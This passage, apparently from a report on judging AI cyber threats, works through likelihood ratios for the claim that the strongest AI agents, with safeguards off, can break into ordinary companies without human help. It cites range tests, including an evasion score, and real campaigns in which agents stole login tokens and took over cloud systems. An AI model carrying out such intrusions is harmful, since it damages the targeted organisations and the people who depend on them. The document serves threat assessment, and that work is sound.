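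Invented probabilities can also produce a result, such as 94%, that looks like a measurement even if every number behind it is a guess. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that industry reports may exaggerate some threats to increase demand for security products.

Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts see where they disagree. Two analysts may both call a threat "serious" even though one expects ten times as much damage as the other. Numbers also let readers test how much a conclusion depends on a guess. In the example with three reports, suppose the starting probability is between 10 and 40% and each likelihood ratio is between 2 and 6. The final probability is then between 47 and 99% if the reports are independent, and between 18 and 80%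 if two of them repeat the third.

This is a good reason to use numbers when examining an argument, but a much weaker reason to let a single estimate decide whether a company may release a model. Even a perfect estimate would not settle that question, because people would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### A judgement from start to finish

The claim "AI agents can break into an ordinary company's network without human help" is about capability and autonomy. It doesn't cover whether criminals already do this, or whether they achieve more with AI than without it.

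Judging the claim requires defining its terms. "AI agents" means agents that use the strongest models of December 2026 with their safeguards off. "Break into" means starting from the internet and gaining control of an important internal system. An "ordinary company" has standard security products and some overdue updates, but nobody watching its network around the clock. "Without human help" means a person provides the goal and the tools, then does nothing more. "Can" means an agent would succeed against at least some such companies, but not necessarily most.

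The agent has to get in from outside, take control once inside, and do both in a single attack on a working company.

The evidence is strongest for taking control of a network once inside it. The Astra models did this in every finished run on AISI's Zero Energy range, and Irregular's tests independently support this. The lack of defenders in AISI's range matters less here than it would for a bank, because the ordinary company in this claim has no one constantly watching its network either. A real network would be larger and messier, which could make the attack harder or easier.

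The evidence that AI can get into systems from outside comes mainly from real attacks. Google says that exploit_agent broke into organisations, and an attacker used hundreds of agents in the campaign against PaperCut servers. The NCSC says that organisations in several sectors have reported incidents involving agent frameworks. Google and the NCSC have both described attacks using the ARTEX framework, so these sources may overlap and should not count as three independent confirmations. Martin reported in September that agents from several AI companies also acted on real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026.

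Evidence that AI can carry out the whole sequence of an attack is weaker. Anthropic describes several operators whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One attack went from a single stolen developer token, which works like a password, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, agents did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. But Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and says that people generally still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The three-hour attack also began with a stolen token, so the agent did not have to gain initial access itself.

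Some evidence counts against the claim. The unaided agent in Yu and colleagues' trial did not reach the internal network in its only run, and the agent whose logs Unit 42 found did not get into any system. Both agents used DeepSeek models instead of the strongest ones available, so their failures are only weak evidence. No public report documents a complete attack of this kind with full logs from both the agent and the victim.

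The next step is to give each group of evidence a likelihood ratio for the whole claim. These ratios are judgements that already include the discounts.

| Evidence | Main reasons for the discount | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by AISI and Irregular | Simulated targets, and an effective starting position inside AISI's network | 3 |
| Agents entering real systems from outside | Overlapping sources and incomplete logs | 3 |
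| Anthropic's ShinyHunters cases | One source, notable cases and some human involvement | 2 |
| Failed attacks and the lack of a fully documented success | Weaker models, and few investigators with complete logs | 0.7 |

Multiplying even odds by the four ratios gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 0.7, or 12.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%. A sceptic might start from odds of 1 to 2 and use ratios of 2, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives 60%. Someone more easily convinced might start from 2 to 1 and use 4, 4, 3 and 0.8, which gives 99%. All three probabilities are above 50%, but they range from "likely" to "almost certain" on the US intelligence agencies' scale.

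The NCSC's blog post about Zero Energy uses the words "possible – perhaps likely", which are more cautious than 93%, and the agency may know of incidents that it has not made public. But the post responds to AISI's test, so adding it to the table as another source would count that test twice. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) uses the stronger phrase "highly likely", but for a different claim, that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient. Attackers can become more efficient while people still direct every attack.

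A written conclusion could read:

> As of December 2026, the strongest AI agents, with their safeguards off, can very likely break into some ordinary companies from the internet and take control of important systems without human help. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because separate evaluators have tested the later stages of such attacks, but the evidence for the whole sequence comes from incomplete accounts of real cases. These agents are unlikely to succeed in most attempts against a company with up-to-date systems and a capable security team. We have low confidence in this second judgement because few tests include human defenders.

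The second paragraph keeps readers from applying the conclusion to better-defended companies. Its evidence includes the AI defenders' results in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* and GPT-6 Astra's middling evasion score in Irregular's tests. The confidence is low because neither result shows how the strongest agents would do against experienced human defenders.

The conclusion should also say what would change it. The first judgement would rise to "almost certain" if matching logs from an agent and its victim covered an entire attack with no human instructions after the start. It would weaken if Google's records showed that people had repeatedly repaired exploit_agent's attacks, or if the strongest agents kept failing in authorised attacks on ordinary companies. The second judgement would change most if evaluators ran the same agents many times against networks with human security teams, with each run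 starting from the internet and ending when the defenders shut the agent out.
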